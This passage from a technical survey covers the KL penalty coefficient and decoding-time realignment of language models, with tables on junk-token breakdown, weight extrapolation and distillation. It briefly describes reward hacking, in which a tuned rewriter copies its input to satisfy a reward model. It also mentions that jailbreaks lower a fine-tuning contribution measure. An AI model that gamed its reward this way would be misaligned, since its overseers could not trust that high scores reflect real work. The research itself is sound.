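Sometimes no value of β works well, and a sweep of λ can then at best find the least bad penalty. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training, with the best model so far as the reference model. Without a penalty, the score began to fall at once, even though the model kept getting more of its training problems right. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a penalty of 1 stopped both the decline and any further progress. Adding a correct answer from the reference model to every group of training answers worked better than any of these penalties. Their explanation is that the KL penalty hardly penalizes a model for abandoning good answers that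 the reference model would have given.

Right-or-wrong rewards seem to pose a further difficulty. At β = 0.001, the closed form multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e<sup>1000</sup> relative to the incorrect ones. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimal model is wrong too rarely to measure, and halving or doubling β would make no visible difference. By the formula, λ would have to fall to 0.005 for accuracy to drop to 94%. If a model trained at this strength behaves noticeably differently at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, it must be far from the optimum. Its distance from the reference model then depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of training. λ can still adjust such a model, but dividing 0.001 by λ does little to predict what retraining would produce.

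The same calculation shows that as the penalty strength β approaches zero, the optimal model approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. With β exactly zero, any model that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same solution every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* connects this to the common observation that, with such training, models get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts, sometimes worse than before training.

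Some newer methods keep a KL penalty but change the reference model. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the model's own weights, which raised accuracy on the OlympiadBench mathematics test from 50.8% to 53.9%. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) and Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) penalise divergence from the version of the model that generated the training responses. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did the same in its GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04, and found that removing the penalty caused errors to increase during training when rewards were sparse.

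In these methods, β limits how far the model moves in one update, not in total. Suppose each of n training rounds reaches the optimum for the same reward, and the result becomes the reference model for the next round. Every round adds r/β to the log-probabilities, apart from a constant, so the final model is the optimum at β/n relative to the original reference model. After ten rounds at β = 0.1, the effective penalty strength is 0.01. Scaling the log-ratio against the original model would still follow the curve of optimal models, but a developer who took β from the training settings would overestimate the effective penalty strength by a factor of ten. The measured divergence from the original model is a better guide to how far training has gone. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports that this kind of measure grew gradually during reinforcement learning as the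 rewards rose.

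## Gains and breakdown beyond the trained strength

Raising λ above 1 often improves a tuned model's text at first, but raising it too far makes the text degenerate. The Reddit summaries improved at penalties weaker than the trained one, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) reports broader measurements. Its experiments used DPO to tune four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on six preference datasets and compared several decoding methods, one of which is equivalent to λ = 4. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, a separate reward model scored the answers at λ = 4 above the tuned model's ordinary output.

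Human readers did not prefer λ = 4 to ordinary decoding, although the reward model had scored it clearly higher. Berdoz and colleagues collected 502 judgments from 40 people on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the Elo scale, which ranks competitors by their wins and losses, λ = 4 scored 1513 and ordinary decoding scored 1524, a gap too small to mean much. A rising reward above λ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that people will prefer the text.

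### Two examples of breakdown

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* gives two examples of what happens as λ increases. In one, the researchers tuned PaLM 2 to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without hallucinations, meaning content not in the list. The reward model was trained on human labels that recorded only whether a rewrite contained hallucinations. The tuning used β = 0.1 and just 60 training examples.

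One input listed two arguments about student debt and bankruptcy. At λ = 0.011, where the model is almost untuned, the rewrite added a claim that student debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, it put both arguments into prose and added nothing. At λ = 5, it repeated them word for word, with the fragments "301." and "text20" between them. The paper prints no answer for λ = 1, the trained strength, so the example shows that tuning reduced hallucination, but not that going past the trained strength helped.

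The other example asks Zephyr-7b how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the answer gives instructions. At λ = ⅙ it declines to condone crime but still offers a general overview, and at λ = 1 it strongly advises against the idea. At λ = 10 the refusal is firmer still, but words run together and capitals turn up in odd places, as in "Intentionaluse of counterfeit or Fake cards". (The label on this answer reads λ = 10, while the paper's text lists 5 and 100 instead.)

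### Reward hacking and numerical breakdown

Copying the arguments and printing "text20" are different failures, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* marks them separately. The copying is reward hacking, because the reward measured only whether a rewrite added content, and a copy adds none. A weaker penalty makes high-reward responses more likely, so a model retrained at 0.1/5 = 0.02 would probably copy too, much as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers did.

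The stray tokens more likely come from multiplying small errors in the log-ratio, and a retrained model would not necessarily produce them. Reinforcement learning at β = 0.02 would have sampled its training responses from the model itself, so if "text20" had started to appear, the reward model could have given it a low score. Scaling the log-ratio by λ during decoding has no such check. Even in reinforcement learning the check is imperfect, since a reward model can also give gibberish a high score, as the sentiment classifier did in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. It is weaker still for DPO, which in its usual form learns from a fixed set of responses.

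A developer can often tell the two failures apart by checking the probability that the tuned model (λ = 1) gives the offending tokens. This probability is usually reasonable for copied text and almost zero for a stray token. The training reward also helps, because it should keep rising during reward hacking and usually drop when the text breaks.

### How an unlikely token takes over

Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> under the reference model and 10<sup>−5</sup> under the tuned model, and the rest of the vocabulary is essentially unchanged. By the next-token formula, the junk token's weight is

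$$\left(10^{-6}\right)^{1-\lambda}\left(10^{-5}\right)^{\lambda} = 10^{\lambda-6}$$

while the weights of all other tokens still add up to about 1. Each increase of 1 in λ makes the junk token's weight ten times larger.

| λ | Share of the junk token | Chance that it appears within 200 tokens | Share of 100 such tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
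| 3 | 0.1% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 1% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 9% | over 99% | 91% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The third column assumes that every position has one such token. At λ = 4 the junk token has only a 1% share, but a response of 200 tokens will probably contain at least one. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given position, so many may have a log-ratio that is too high by accident. With 100 such tokens at a position, junk takes half the probability at λ = 4 instead of λ = 6.

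Training does little to prevent this. At a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>, the tuned model produces the junk token about once in 100,000 draws, so the reward model rarely scores it. The change adds about 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence at that position, so the KL penalty hardly discourages the change either. Berdoz and colleagues add that DPO datasets are relatively small, which leaves the log-ratios of rare tokens poorly fitted.

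They also note that the tokens that hold a sentence together may be likely under both models and so have small log-ratios. If the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.95, its log-ratio cannot exceed log(1/0.95) = 0.05, because no probability can exceed 1. At λ = 10 that adds at most 0.5 to its unnormalised score, while the junk token's log-ratio of 2.3 adds 23. This could explain the missing spaces in the Zephyr answer. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and a small error in their log-ratios can give the wrong one the higher score.

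Rounding the weights to four bits may have made the Zephyr example worse. At λ = 10, the combined logits are ten times the tuned logits minus nine times the reference logits. If rounding adds independent errors of equal size to both sets of logits, the error in the combined logits is about 13 times as large as in either set alone.

### Restricting the candidates

Most decoding software can already exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The Zephyr demonstration used both, with k = 50 and p = 0.95, but the text still broke down at high λ.

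This may be because such limits usually apply to the final probabilities, after the logits have been combined. In the junk-token example, a top-p limit of 0.95 would normally remove the junk token at λ = 2. At λ = 5, the other tokens' probabilities add up to only 91%, so the junk token stays in. At λ = 10, it is the only token left.

A cut-off based on the tuned model's own probabilities avoids this, because that model gives the junk token a probability of only 0.001%. Berdoz and colleagues use a rule from contrastive decoding, which keeps a token only if the tuned model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. Their method then picks the remaining token with the highest log-ratio. This is the limit of the next-token formula as λ goes to infinity, restricted to the tokens that pass the cut-off. If the top token has a probability of 50%, the cut-off is 5%, which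 is 5,000 times the junk token's probability. If the top token has a probability above 91%, no other token can pass, so the log-ratio has no effect.

This method scored higher than λ = 4 in all 24 combinations. The human judges preferred it to λ = 4 in 70.8% of comparisons and to ordinary decoding in 58.7%. If the 502 judgments were spread evenly over the four methods compared with it, the 58.7% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the advantage over ordinary decoding is only just detectable. On the open model OLMo-2-13B, GPT-4-turbo preferred the method to ordinary decoding for 75.2% of 805 prompts. Berdoz and colleagues report that choosing by log-ratio alone, without the limit, typically produces degenerate text.

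The limit does not protect against reward hacking, because plausible tokens can still lead to bad responses. It also did not help in one of three tests on models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With the Skywork dataset, the reward was 7.22 for ordinary decoding, 3.48 at λ = 4 and 3.02 with the limit. The other two datasets showed gains. Berdoz and colleagues therefore restrict their main claim to models tuned with DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

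*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares results with and without the limit. Its method steers a briefly fine-tuned model with a vector computed from that model's log-ratios against the pretrained model. With the limit, 55.48% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on TruthfulQA were truthful. Without it, only 0.02% were, and the example answer in the paper is a run of exclamation marks. The paper attributes the failure to tokens with extremely small reference probabilities. But its formula also multiplies each log-ratio by the token's own probability, which should keep the adjustments to rare tokens small. A collapse this complete may instead come from a failed calculation, such as taking the logarithm of a probability that the computer had rounded to zero.

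A gentler remedy is to keep unlikely tokens but stop scaling them. Mitchell and colleagues tried this in emulated fine-tuning. They reset the weight to 1 for every token outside the small tuned model's top-p set, so those tokens kept that model's probability before renormalization. In the junk-token example, the equivalent rule would hold the junk token near 0.001% at any λ.

| Top-p threshold | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness score |
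|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The benefit was modest at best. A drop from 0.300 to 0.289 is about three fewer errors on 256 prompts, the size of the paper's test sets, while the stricter filters added a dozen or more. Mitchell and colleagues also filtered a different log-ratio, between a large and a small pretrained model, and did not multiply it by a coefficient. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a reset would work at λ = 5, where the problem is much larger.

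Steering can also be done without a coefficient. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) steers a large model with the difference between two small models trained on different data. The paper notes that adding a scaled difference can recover the target model exactly only if the true difference between the large model and the target is linear in the logits. As an alternative, it bans the k tokens on which the two small models diverge most in the unwanted direction. A ban cannot promote a junk token, but noisy rare tokens could take places on the ban list that should go to likelier tokens.

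### Coefficients that vary by token

A fixed λ applies the same multiplier at every position, even where the next token is obvious. At those positions, the right token can gain little probability and a junk token has no serious competitor, so a large λ adds risk with little benefit. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore adjust the strength during generation, often using entropy to measure the model's uncertainty.

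*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) does this for models that describe images. It computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, compares it with typical values from a calibration set, and converts the result into a maximum steering strength between two fixed bounds. The maximum is low when the model is confident and high when it is uncertain. In four example cases, the method reduced mentions of objects that were not in the image and left words unrelated to the image mostly unchanged.

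*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that steers only when entropy exceeds a threshold and otherwise samples from the untuned model. Choosing positions by entropy worked more reliably than steering at random positions, at the start of the response, or at positions chosen from the model's attention patterns. Steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best results for the computation used, and steering too many could reduce quality. With Qwen3 models, steering as few as 20% of tokens could match or beat the developers' instruction-tuned versions.

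Instead of a log-ratio, those experiments used a separate network that predicts the final reward of a partial response, and they scored responses with reward models. The case for applying the same rule to λ is therefore indirect, but two other results support it. Mitchell and colleagues found that adding a large model's knowledge to a small tuned model substantially changed the next-token probabilities at only a few positions. Berdoz and colleagues selected by log-ratio while keeping several candidate responses at once. Scores fell rapidly as they kept more candidates, until they turned the adjustment off wherever the model was confident.

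He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, calculate the coefficient at each token from a limit on the KL divergence. They mix a "safe" model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a stronger "risky" model that may have memorised copyrighted books. With the safe model as the reference model, their formula is interpolation with λ between 0 and 1. At each step, the method does the following:

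1. Add a fixed allowance to the divergence budget, measured in nats.
2. Find the largest λ, up to 1, at which the mixture's divergence from the safe model stays within the available budget.
3. Sample a token from the mixture.
4. Subtract the divergence of that step and carry over what remains.

The divergences of the steps add up on average to the divergence of the whole response, so the method guarantees an upper limit on the total. It also reduces the starting budget if the prompt contains tokens to which the risky model assigns a much higher probability than the safe model does, as in the opening of a famous novel. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's.

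Developers could also use a divergence budget to choose λ above 1, but they would still need a plausibility limit to keep out junk tokens. In the earlier example, a budget of 0.1 nats per token would cap λ at about 4.1, where the junk token already has a probability of 1.2%.

Hu, Han and colleagues choose one strength per task instead. For each token in a set of labelled examples, they estimate the step that would bring the model's probabilities closest to the correct answer, then average these steps. This raised one fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model's average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests from 75.45% to 77.06%. That comparison is with the fine-tuned model alone, so it does not measure the calculated strength's advantage over a sensible fixed one.

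### Why no coefficient is safe for every model

A given λ changes a heavily tuned model more than a lightly tuned one. If the heavier tuning produces log-ratios four times as large, λ = 1 on the heavily tuned model gives the same result as λ = 4 on the lightly tuned one, and λ = 4 gives the same result as λ = 16.

In one such case, Berdoz and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset twice, once by training low-rank adapters and once by training all its weights. The table shows the average reward of the model's answers.

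| Decoding method | Adapters only | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Tuned model | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| λ = 4 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Highest log-ratio among plausible tokens | 2.21 | 1.59 |

Setting λ = 4 raised the lightly tuned model to the ordinary score of the fully tuned one, but lowered the fully tuned model below the reference model. Both runs used β = 0.1, so this difference could not be predicted from the training settings. On the other five datasets, λ = 4 improved the same fully tuned model, and it improved a fully tuned 1-billion-parameter model on all six.

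The junk-token calculation gives a rough estimate of where trouble starts. A single junk token reaches half the probability when

$$\lambda \approx \frac{-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\log \pi(v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

provided the rest of the vocabulary stays about the same. In the example this is 13.8/2.3 = 6. With a tuning that moved the token's log-probability only a tenth as far, it would be 60. This fits with Goodfire's coherent text at λ = 21 from an early checkpoint. Even the KL divergence, a better common scale than λ, can miss rare junk.

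Response length also matters, even for a single pair of models. At λ = 4, the junk token in the example has about a 9% chance of appearing in the first ten tokens and an 86% chance in the first 200, so a coefficient that looks safe in a sweep over short answers can still spoil long ones.

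## Putting the coefficient into training or into one network

Running two models for every user takes a lot of compute, and retraining at the chosen penalty takes another full training run. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that use less compute, either by building a chosen λ into one network or by keeping λ adjustable without a complete second model.

### Scaling the weights

The cheapest option is to apply the formula to the models' weights instead of their logits. If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the combined model is

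$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

A developer computes the weights for a given λ once and then decodes at ordinary speed. Each new λ requires new weights, so varying λ between users is awkward and varying it between tokens is impractical.

If tuning changed the weights only slightly, multiplying the weight change by λ has nearly the same effect as multiplying the logit shift by λ, because a small weight change shifts each logit roughly in proportion. The two methods differ in the terms that grow with the square of the weight change. Suppose tuning raised a logit by 2, of which 1.8 is proportional to the weight change and 0.2 grows with its square. Scaling the logit shift raises the logit by 2λ, while scaling the weight change raises it by 1.8λ + 0.2λ².

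| λ | Shift from scaling logits | Shift from scaling weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 38 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, looked at the squared terms in models tuned by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In a single linear layer, both the weight matrix W and the input x change, because earlier layers have changed too:

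$$(W + \lambda\Delta W)(x + \lambda\Delta x) = Wx + \lambda(\Delta W\,x + W\Delta x) + \lambda^2\,\Delta W\Delta x$$

They found the last term negligible compared with the middle one. Most weights also changed almost linearly during training. For over 70% of the weights, a straight line explained more than 70% of the variation over time. In supervised fine-tuning, a straight line typically explained about 40%.

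Wang and colleagues then extrapolated from two checkpoints of one training run, using the earlier checkpoint as the reference model. If log-probabilities change at a constant rate during training, λ = 3 predicts the model after three times as many steps. Extrapolating the logits gave an average score of 46.7% on four mathematics and programming tests, against 44.8% for real training. Extrapolating the weights from steps 0 and 300 worked best at λ = 3, or about step 900, and then got worse as errors in the estimated direction grew. When they alternated 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones, the model exceeded 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

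*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* repeated its MT-Bench sweep on Zephyr-7b with combined weights and found that this worked, but performed worse than combining logits.

### Gains and limits of weight extrapolation

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested extrapolation more widely. Their method, ExPO, starts from the tuned model and adds α times the weight change from tuning, so λ is 1 + α. They argue that if quality was still rising along the line from the reference model to the tuned one, a small step past the tuned model should raise it further. They used a reward model to choose α between 0.1 and 0.5 for each of twelve public chat models.

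All twelve models improved on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a stronger model's. A 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model had the largest gain in win rate, from 36.1% to 46.2%. Its gain shrank to 2.3 points after adjusting for GPT-4's preference for long answers, so most of it probably came from length. The Zephyr model from the DeRa experiments gained only 0.04 on MT-Bench, which is expected because its score in the earlier sweep had peaked near λ = 1.

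Zheng and colleagues also trained a Zephyr model with DPO on different shares of the preference data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

| Share of data | Tuned model | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

A model trained on 20% of the data and then extrapolated beat the fully trained model. The gain was much smaller with 40% of the data, where even a small α made answers far longer. Preferred answers in the dataset average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so the model had probably learned to write longer answers, and extrapolation amplified that tendency. More epochs or a higher learning rate also reduced the benefit.

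The method also needs a suitable pair of models. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its supervised fine-tuned version made answers worse, and extrapolating between models derived from different pretrained models soon produced a collapsed model. Extrapolation brought no improvement for two models that shared an ancestor but may have been trained separately. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly found that, for models that generate driving scenarios, extrapolating directly between two tuned models quickly became unstable, while adding multiples of the learned preference changes was much more stable.

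Later work on reinforcement learning shows that output can remain stable without improving. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated between checkpoints of a code model trained with checkers of different strictness. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5. Over that range, fewer programs exceeded their resource limits but more gave wrong answers, and at extreme values the text collapsed. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) compared extrapolated weights with those from real training. By step 500, the similarity in direction had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35, where 1 means identical, and the extrapolated change was 2.7 times as large as the real one.

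### Distilling the scaled logits

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues introduce TrRa, which trains a single model to reproduce the scaled logits. It starts from the reference model and minimises the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those given by the DeRa formula at a chosen λ. Training requires both the reference and tuned models, but afterwards the new model runs alone. Even if it matched the formula perfectly, it would share the formula's inability to look beyond the next token.

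Their reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model whose responses are often very long. The tuned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other developers had trained from the reference model using 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The student trained for only 200 steps of 16 examples each, on solutions of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average reduction in response length.

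| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.83% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |
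| λ = 2, second round | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |
| λ = 2, third round | 14.58 | 15.42 | 75.93 | 60.48% |

The paper's main claim is a saving of 54.63% without loss of performance, compared with 33.86% for DeepScaleR. The claim is fair against the reference model, because the student got only two fewer of 240 sampled answers right on AIME 2024 and did better on the other two tests. But the student scored about eight points below DeepScaleR on AIME 2024 and four points below on MATH-500. The result at λ = 1.5 is more useful in practice, because the student matched or beat DeepScaleR on every test and still wrote shorter answers.

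The 54.63% comes from a second round, in which the first student replaced DeepScaleR as the tuned model. In theory, two rounds at λ = 2 amount to λ = 4, and three to λ = 8. But the second round shortened answers more than a single round at λ = 10, and the third scored half as much on AIME 2024. The students evidently did not match their targets exactly, and each round probably added errors to the log-ratio that the next round doubled.

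### Distillation on the student's own text

TrRa trains on solutions that another model wrote. On-policy distillation instead lets the student write the responses and uses the teacher to score each token, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, noticed that its usual objective is a penalised reward in disguise. For any reference model,

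$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The first term on the right is a log-ratio reward, and the average of the second over the student's responses is the KL penalty at β = 1. Their method, ExOPD, multiplies the reward by λ:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

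The optimum of this objective is the realigned model, with the teacher as the tuned model. For whole responses, the objective would include the look-ahead that DeRa omits. In practice, training credits each token only with its own scores, which leads back to the next-token formula. In the earlier three-token example, the teacher gives the last token a probability of 0.50, and the target for a student at λ = 1.25 would be 0.58.

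Yang and colleagues tested whether a student could outperform its teacher. They tuned Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, separately for mathematics and programming, then used the two resulting models as teachers and distilled each back into the original model.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Weight extrapolation (ExPO) | 45.8 | 61.0 |
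| Distillation, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Distillation, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

At λ = 1.25, the student outscored its teacher by 2.0 points in mathematics and 0.9 in programming. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher only to 46.9, so stopping its training early does not fully explain the student's lead. A single student distilled from both teachers also beat each in its own field. The margins are small, and the table does not include two-model decoding at λ = 1.25, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the coefficient and how much from training on the student's own text.

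Small students still scored far below a large teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, λ = 1.25 raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3 and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4. The choice of reference model also matters here, because the log-ratio between a large teacher and a small untuned student partly reflects their difference in size. Using the teacher's own earlier version as the reference removes that effect. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, this improved the student further but required running a larger reference model during training.

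Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student learns to favor tokens whose log-ratios are too large by accident. Training on the student's own output does not prevent this, because the reward for those tokens comes from the same faulty log-ratio. Answers grew longer even at λ = 1.25.

*ErrOPD* (2026) and *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) use λ = 1.25 for ExOPD. But according to *REOPD* (2026), a uniform coefficient can amplify extreme log-ratios and needs separate tuning for each training setting. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) adds that the coefficient's effect depends on the size of the log-ratios, as it does in decoding.

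### A second set of logits from one extra layer

A distilled student has one fixed λ. InRa, an inference-time method by Zhu and colleagues, keeps λ adjustable by adding one layer to the reference model. They copy the bottom layer, set the final weight matrices of the copy's attention and feed-forward parts to zero, and insert the copy before the original. Both parts then add nothing to their input, so the new layer initially passes everything through unchanged. Training updates only this layer.

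During decoding, one stream of activations goes through the new layer and another skips it. Both then run through all the original layers, producing the tuned and reference logits for the DeRa formula. The bottom is a good place for the extra layer because early layers have the most influence in preference tuning. Llama-3.1-8B won 24.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, when only its bottom layer was trained, and 8.2% when only its top layer was trained.

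For Qwen2.5-7B, the new layer has 222 million parameters and takes up about 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a second model would take up over 14 gigabytes. Training the layer took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. But each token requires nearly twice the computation, and the two streams need separate caches, which doubles the cache size. Zhu and colleagues report that throughput falls, but they don't say by how much. Merging the streams in an early layer would avoid most of the extra memory and computation, but it often produced runs of exclamation marks.

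They used the method to control how long a reasoning model thinks. The reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and they trained the extra layer on short solutions with the thinking removed. A λ of 0 therefore gives slow thinking and a λ of 1 gives fast thinking.

| λ | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.00% | 11,224 | 88.98% | 3,925 |
| 0 | 51.67% | 10,576 | 87.83% | 3,667 |
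| 0.25 | 47.50% | 9,942 | 87.95% | 3,073 |
| 0.5 | 42.92% | 8,718 | 86.40% | 2,291 |
| 0.75 | 11.25% | 712 | 70.85% | 480 |
| 1 | 11.25% | 619 | 70.40% | 440 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the control is gradual, and on MATH-500 it cuts token use by over a third and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the change is more abrupt. Moving slightly away from fast thinking, to λ = −0.25, raised accuracy by an average of four points across the two tests shown and AIME 2025.

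They also compared the extra layer with DeRa on chat models tuned with DPO. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates as judged by Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Full DPO, λ = 1 | Two models, λ = 2 | Extra layer, λ = 1 | Extra layer, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 19.8 | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 34.3 |

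The extra layer nearly matches full DPO at λ = 1, but on the two larger models it gains less from extrapolation. It also made Qwen2.5-7B worse at follow-up questions, with the MT-Bench score for the second question falling from 7.53 at λ = 0.5 to 5.58 at λ = 2. Two-model decoding scored 8.28 at λ = 2. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when asked to list the car colours, it listed colours that are popular in general. Zhu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the preference data, which contained only single questions. More supervised training on long conversations raised the score at λ = 2 to 7.06. Using λ = 2 for the first question and 0.3 for the second gave 7.71, but this adjustment would not be possible with a distilled model.

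A further test on Qwen2.5-7B adds a measurement missing from the Zephyr experiments. As λ rose from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the model's GSM8K score fell steadily, from 82.2 to 77.8, 72.7, 69.0 and 65.5. At least for this model, a sweep of λ would have revealed the loss in mathematics before any retraining.

### Scaling inside every layer

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, apply a coefficient at each layer instead of at the end. Let f<sub>ref</sub> and f<sub>tuned</sub> be what a given layer of each model adds to the current activations x. They replace the tuned model's layer with

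$$x_{\text{next}} = x + f_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\left(f_{\text{tuned}}(x) - f_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

so α = 0 gives the pretrained model and α = 1 the tuned one. For small changes, this also agrees with scaling the logits. For larger ones, each layer receives input that the coefficient has already altered, so the effects compound.

The experiments varied α from 0.75 to 1.25 in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Choosing α separately for each subject significantly improved accuracy on 71% of MMLU subjects, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.7% depending on the model. The coefficient also amplifies incidental effects of tuning, such as changes in stated opinions. At α = 1.25, Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

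Nuti and colleagues use this to support a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response, rather than offering it as a way to improve models. They found that three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training) lower that contribution. Computing the measure requires both models and about two forward passes, and the scaled model also has to run both versions of every layer.

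### Comparing the routes

| Route | Memory when decoding | Speed | Training | Changing λ | Fidelity to the next-token formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models' logits | Two models, two caches | About half | None | At any token | Exact |
| Combined weights | One model | Ordinary | None | New weights | Close for small changes |
| Distillation | One model | Ordinary | One run per λ | New run | Depends on the student |
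| Extra bottom layer | One model and a layer, two caches | Reduced | One layer | At any token | Exact, but with a different tuned model |
| Scaling in every layer | Two models | About half | None | At any token | Close for small changes |

For a single fixed λ, combining the weights takes very little work to try. A developer can compare the result with two-model decoding on the same prompts and use distillation only if the quality drops. If λ has to vary between users or within a conversation, the extra layer saves most of the memory for weights but little computation.

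The evidence for all of these shortcuts is mainly benchmark scores, which cannot establish that they reproduce a model trained at β/λ. A student that outscores its teacher may be a better model and still differ from the one that training with a weaker penalty would have produced.

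## The same scaling in image generators, 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison between realigned and retrained models comes from image generators. Two research groups adapted DeRa to them and arrived at the same simple update. One group derived it for single sampling steps and the other for whole images, and the whole-image derivation helps explain why large values of λ fail.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

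A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over several dozen steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current version, x<sub>t</sub>. The sampler uses this estimate to compute the mean of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner versions, then draws the next version, x<sub>t−1</sub>, from that distribution. In the standard formulas, given in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026), the network determines only the mean, and a fixed schedule sets the variance.

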